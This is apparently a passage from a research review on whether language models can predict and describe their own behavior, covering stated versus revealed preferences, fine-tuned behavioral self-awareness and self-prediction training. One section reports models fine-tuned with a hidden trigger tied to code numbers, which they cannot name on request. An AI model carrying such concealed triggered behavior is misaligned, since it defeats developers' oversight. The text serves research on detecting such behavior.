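The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences can also depend on which answers a study allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values drawn from a set of 16, such as privacy and truthfulness. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system that monitors a clinical trial, and used each model's choices to infer how it ranked the values. The score is the correlation between the stated and inferred rankings.

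When models had to pick a side in both the abstract value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B's was about 0.2. The researchers then allowed models to answer "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations rose too. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, correlations fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained.

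A forced choice records a preference even when the model has none, which adds noise to the ranking. Leaving out these arbitrary answers removes the noise but can distort the ranking. Suppose a model has a preference in all 15 comparisons involving truthfulness and chooses truthfulness in 12 of them, a win rate of 80%. If it is neutral in 13 of the 15 comparisons involving creativity and prefers creativity in the other two, creativity has a win rate of 100% and ranks higher. With only 16 values, a few such cases can change the correlation considerably.

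Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of priorities into its system prompt and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models the match became worse. If a copy doesn't follow its stated priorities even when told to, knowing them isn't enough to predict what it will choose.

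Some mismatches come from the scenarios themselves. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to prompts in *Alignment Revisited* that cast the model as Peter, an attractive man with an $80,000 income. The model's choice may then reflect its prediction of what Peter would do. However, Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, defends forced choices between two reasonable options.

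Mahajan and colleagues did not test for generic knowledge either. Their 16 values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published, so a model could rank them by what AI companies generally ask of their assistants. A high correlation between its ranking and its choices might then reflect norms common to most assistants. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would put one value above another, and included a generic-agent question as a control. The models' answers about themselves correlated with their behavior at only +0.09, against +0.16 for their answers to the generic-agent question.

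## Training a model to know its own behavior

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's main tests were not trained to forecast their own rates. Training can teach a model something about its own behavior, but it also changes the behavior the model is forecasting.

### Describing a habit learned from examples

A model can sometimes describe a habit it learned in training, even if nobody described that habit to it. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, call this behavioral self-awareness. They had GPT-4o write 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a riskier and a safer option, such as a 50% chance of $100 or a guaranteed $50. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance". They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to always choose the riskier option or, with the answers flipped, the safer one.

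When asked afterward to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the GPT-4o model trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The model trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's most common answers were "balanced" (34%) and "cautious" (29%). The models had no examples of their choices in context and didn't write out any reasoning, so the descriptions had to come from their weights.

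One question tested whether a model could use this knowledge without stating it. The prompt included a rule that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, followed by a question about what photosynthesis is. In the published example, the risk-seeking model answers in German. Models trained on risky choices consistently reported a greater willingness to take risks than models trained on safe ones, across seven kinds of question and five training runs.

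A second experiment used a habit that is harder to spot. In the game Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without saying it first. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant steered the user toward a word such as "bark", for example by talking about trees. Each conversation stopped just before the user said the word, and the training text didn't include the word or the rules of the game. The fine-tuned models still identified the word in a list of 100 with a score above 0.9.

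They also asked the tuned models 1,000 times to write a program that estimates how likely it is that a user's message came from a conversation with the tuned model rather than another model. About 60% of the programs contained the word "bark". Given "bark" as the message, the programs returned 0.67 on average. They also returned higher values for real messages to the tuned model than for messages to GPT-4o. These estimates are close to forecasts because anyone can check them against what users write.

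### Whose habit the model describes

After training on risky choices, the models also tended to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as fairly risk-seeking, although the effect was weaker than for "you". Betley and colleagues then added training questions about six other people, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give. This removed nearly all of the effect on descriptions of other people, even those not included in the added questions. A model's description of itself as risk-seeking is therefore hard to interpret without its description of somebody else, just as a self-forecast is hard to interpret without a generic-agent question.

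The models could also tell the habits of two personas apart. In some training conversations, the system prompt was a version of "Simulate Quanta-Lingua" (the name is made up), and the assistant steered the user toward a different word than it did by default. Five models learned "ring" for their default persona and "bark" for Quanta-Lingua, and five learned the reverse. When Betley and colleagues later asked about each persona, the models usually matched it with the right word. When asked which persona was more likely to steer a conversation toward a given word, they gave the correct answer a probability of 0.82.

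A model in its default context correctly described what its copies do when told to simulate Quanta-Lingua. This is close to a test of whether a model can predict a copy that has a different system prompt. But the model's training had paired the name with the behavior many times, so the result doesn't show that a model can work out the effect of a system prompt it has never seen.

The models identified their own habit less reliably than Quanta-Lingua's. Betley and colleagues replaced the wrong answer with an invented name that an untrained model would be likely to choose, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The tuned models gave the right answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua but only 0.18 when it was "you". GPT-4o without the training gave 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that models already have fixed ideas about themselves but none about Quanta-Lingua.

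In another version, the secret word depended on a code number in the user's message. The tuned models gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behavior depends in an unusual way on some feature of the message. Models trained on the same conversations, but with codes unrelated to the word, gave it 0.75. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has such a trigger, then samples one answer and gets "yes", that probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.75), or about 56%. When the question included a code, the models described their behavior about as well as models trained on a single word. Forecasting also means going from context to behavior in this way. The models failed at the reverse, naming the code that would make them steer toward a given word, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't learn it by asking.

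### From a label to a forecast

A word such as "bold" could describe a copy that takes the risky option 60% of the time or one that takes it 95% of the time. In the risk experiment, the label was enough to predict most choices on similar questions because the training examples always favored the same side. But a developer could not use it to predict in which situations the model gambles more often, which is what Blandfort and Pawar asked their models to forecast.

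An accurate label also does not require privileged access. Anyone who read the 500 questions and answers could see that the model tends to choose risky options. Such a label would not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, because the training data implies it.

Numerical weights can describe a habit more precisely than a label. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied whether models can report the weights that training has given to different considerations in their decisions. Suppose a model chooses between apartments by scoring each on price and location and giving price a weight *w*:

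value = *w* × price score + (1 − *w*) × location score

Apartment A scores 8 for price and 3 for location, and apartment B scores 5 and 9. The model prefers A whenever *w*, its weight on price, is above 2/3. If the true weight is 0.7 and the model reports 0.6, a forecast based on the report would be wrong here but right about most choices that are less close. One reported weight can therefore predict many choices, including untested ones. An outsider could also estimate the weight from the model's past choices, so an accurate report alone is not evidence of a self-advantage.

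According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of this research, models trained to describe their decisions can do it well in the restricted settings they were trained for, but nobody has shown that the skill carries over to very different kinds of questions.

### The moving-target problem

To train a model to predict itself, researchers record its behavior and use that record as the correct answers, or labels. Training on these labels changes the model's weights, so the trained model may no longer behave as the labels describe. Suppose a model learns the labels for 100 yes-or-no prompts perfectly, but training changes its own answers to 20 of them. Its predictions are then 100% accurate for the original model but only 80% accurate for itself.

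The fine-tuned model is not strictly a copy of the original, because their weights differ. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, but the combination is still a different model. When the fine-tuned model predicts the original's behavior, it is therefore making a cross-prediction about a very similar model.

Which of the two scores matters depends on which model customers will use. If they use the tuned model, its forecasts have to match its new behavior. If the developer keeps the original in service and uses the tuned model only for forecasts, those forecasts have to match the original's behavior, so the labels remain valid even though training changed the tuned model.

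For a tuned model that will be used itself, one remedy is to measure its behavior, replace the labels, and train the original model again on the new ones. Suppose the model answers "yes" to 40% of some set of questions, and that after training its rate is 46% plus one tenth of whatever number it learned to report:

| Round | Rate the model learns to report | Its rate after training | Error (points) |
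|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| 3 | 51% | 51.1% | 0.1 |

The label and the behavior converge to about 51.1%, called a fixed point. They converge this quickly because the behavior depends only weakly on the label. If the dependence were strong, the process would need more rounds or might never settle.

### Changing the behavior after training

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself change to match when its behavior changes. They took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked for a prediction. In their illustration, the model continues a list of countries with "Somalia" before the additional training and with "China" after it. When the retrained model is asked to predict the second character of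 its answer, it would say "o" if it still relied on its old behavior and "h" if its prediction had changed to match the new behavior.

On new prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, most of its forecasts were wrong, but they matched the new behavior more often (35.4%) than the old (21.7%). GPT-4 showed a similar pattern and GPT-3.5 a much weaker one. If a forecast can't match both behaviors, about 43% of GPT-4o's forecasts matched neither.

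This is consistent with self-simulation, in which changing the weights changes both the model's answer and its prediction of that answer. A model that had memorized facts about its old answers would have kept predicting those answers.

Another possible explanation is that Claude's answers made GPT-4o more predictable, but the result held when Binder and colleagues selected test prompts so that guessing the most common answer would work equally well before and after the change. The new training might also have changed what GPT-4o expects any assistant to answer. Binder and colleagues argue that another model given the same examples would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. A direct test would be to train a second model to predict GPT-4o, fine-tune it on the same 1,000 answers from Claude, and check whether its predictions also moved toward GPT-4o's new behavior, but they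 report no such comparison.

Models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves when they were further trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this decline, but Binder and colleagues left them out to keep the experiment simple. A developer who updates a model after training it in self-prediction might need to repeat some of that training.

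### Training a model to state its rates

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on rates rather than single answers. They used questions from 151 categories of behavior, each asked in two forms, so that the answer showing the behavior is "yes" in one form and "no" in the other. The quantity of interest was

gap = rate of the behavior when "yes" shows it − rate when "no" shows it

A model that shows a behavior in 80% of questions of the first form and 55% of the second has a gap of 25 percentage points. Overall rates are similar across models, but the gaps hardly correlate between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants does little to help predict the gaps.

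In training, the model saw a few example questions and had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes". Blandfort and Pawar then compared the gap it predicted with its measured behavior in 40 categories kept out of training. The table gives the correlations, which would be about 0.98 for a perfect predictor.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its original behavior | Change in behavior (points) |
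|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

All four models predicted their own gaps better after training. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be. The scores as labeled support this for Qwen, whose forecasts match its original behavior better than its new behavior, but show the opposite for Llama, which scores 0.74 for its original behavior and 0.93 for its new behavior. Llama's two scores may have been switched. According to a note, its score for new behavior is probably too low because it is based on fewer questions, which would fit 0.74 better than 0.93. Either way, the two scores differ most for Llama, which changed most, and hardly at all for Gemma and DeepSeek, which changed least.

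This makes the contrast with Binder and colleagues less clear. In their experiment, the behavior changed in a separate round of training with no new labels, and the forecasts were about single answers that the model could simulate. In Blandfort and Pawar's, the behavior changed as a side effect of learning to report the old rates. If a model stores such a rate as a fact, there is no reason to expect the stored rate to change when the behavior does. But if the figures for Llama are correct as labeled, its forecasts moved with its behavior here too.

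The high correlations also don't show that Llama has an advantage in predicting itself. A different model trained on the same labels might have learned equally well how Llama's gap varies with question subject.

### Whether the training carries over

Blandfort and Pawar next ran the tuned models on their main evaluations. On DiscrimEval, forecasts from a description improved for all four models, by between 0.04 and 0.41 in correlation. But for three of them, the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor. Training had made their behavior more typical and therefore easier to guess. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted one improvement from the other:

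model-specific gain = improvement in self-forecasts − improvement in the cross-model average

For Gemma this was 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29, the largest of the four. The smallest was Qwen's, at about 0.07.

Forecasts of sycophancy and exam performance did not consistently improve. On sycophancy, the correlation for Gemma's forecasts fell from −0.11 to −0.34, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.29. Forecasts made from the exact test items didn't consistently improve either.

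In another version of the training, the model predicted only how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical model. This raised Gemma's model-specific gain on DiscrimEval to 0.40, but DeepSeek's disappeared. On sycophancy, DeepSeek gained about 0.15.

Finally, they repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 questions about properties of single answers:

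| Model | Most-common-answer baseline | Single answers, before | Single answers, after | Rates from a description, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% | +0.18, +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% | +0.13, +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% | +0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% | +0.02, +0.04 |

The results replicate, in newer models, the finding that training greatly improves predictions of single answers. Before training, Gemma and DeepSeek were already well above the baseline, whereas in 2024 only GPT-4o beat it, and only slightly. The replication doesn't include cross-prediction, so it gives no new evidence of a self-advantage.

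The models got better at predicting single answers but not much better at predicting rates. Llama's accuracy on single answers rose by almost 28 percentage points, while the correlation between its predicted and actual rates rose by 0.01. With the exact test items, Llama's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.50, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.40 to 0.33. A high score on single answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict how often it misbehaves.

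Blandfort and Pawar suggest two experiments that could show where the difficulty lies. In the first, a researcher would have the model write its answer to each test item and then turn that answer into a prediction. If this made its predictions more accurate, that would mean the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted. In the second, the researcher would show the model all the items at once, ask for the overall rate, and compare the result with the average of its forecasts for each item. If the overall forecast were worse, the model's main difficulty would be combining many cases.

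### Rewarding correct predictions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. Zeng and colleagues used another method, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Each prediction received up to 1 point for correctness and another 0.5 for using the required format.

The training questions came from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four in the benchmark. Another language model proposed edits to the questions, meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it unchanged. The researchers ran the target on the original and edited questions and labeled each edit by whether the answer changed. The editing model often misjudged what an edit would do, and the researchers sent failed edits back to it for revision.

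Training on all the task types together raised the average skill of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. It also helped Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because the benchmark gives malformed replies the worst possible score and training rewards correct formatting.

Training on one type of question often improved predictions on others, though by uneven amounts. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably, and adding reinforcement learning afterward didn't fix this. Blandfort and Pawar used supervised fine-tuning, which may be one reason their gains were so narrow. But most of Zeng and colleagues' question types concern a single prompt, and moving between them is a smaller step than moving from single prompts to rates across many situations.

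Another training set used longer interactions and covered 20 behaviors, such as self-preservation. A language model simulated the user and the tools, and another model proposed an edit partway through the conversation. The target model then predicted the score, from 1 to 10, that a judge would give its later behavior. Training only on these questions improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the single-prompt benchmark but made Qwen3 8B worse.

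Nearly all the labels came from the model before training, so here too they could have become outdated as training changed the model's behavior. Zeng and colleagues tested this by remeasuring the labels at intervals on the partly trained model, and found no significant difference in the results. Their benchmark also scores each model against its behavior after training, so the gains don't come from describing the original model.

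This is compatible with the changes Blandfort and Pawar found. Zeng and colleagues used what they describe as relatively small LoRA updates, and many of their labels are coarse. Suppose an edit led a model to a wrong answer in 80% of runs before training and 70% after. A label that records only whether the most common answer changed would still be correct, but a label that records the rate would be off by 10 percentage points.

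### Comparing models after training

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well fine-tuned models could predict the likelihood that an edit would change another model's answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, but Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

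The result for Llama does not rule out a self-advantage, because Qwen is the stronger model. Suppose Qwen scores 0.62 at predicting Llama's behavior and 0.70 at predicting its own, while Llama scores 0.60 on its own behavior and 0.58 on Qwen's. Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama does, but the earlier calculation that cancels out general skill still gives a self-advantage of (0.60 + 0.70 − 0.62 − 0.58)/2 = 0.05. A developer who wants to predict Llama's behavior would still do better with Qwen.

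Other experiments on how changes to a prompt affect a model's answer also disagree. Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves, while Li and colleagues found an advantage when models predicted the effect of a hint. The hint result would be more convincing if a model closely related to the target had received the same training and still predicted the target's answers less accurately.
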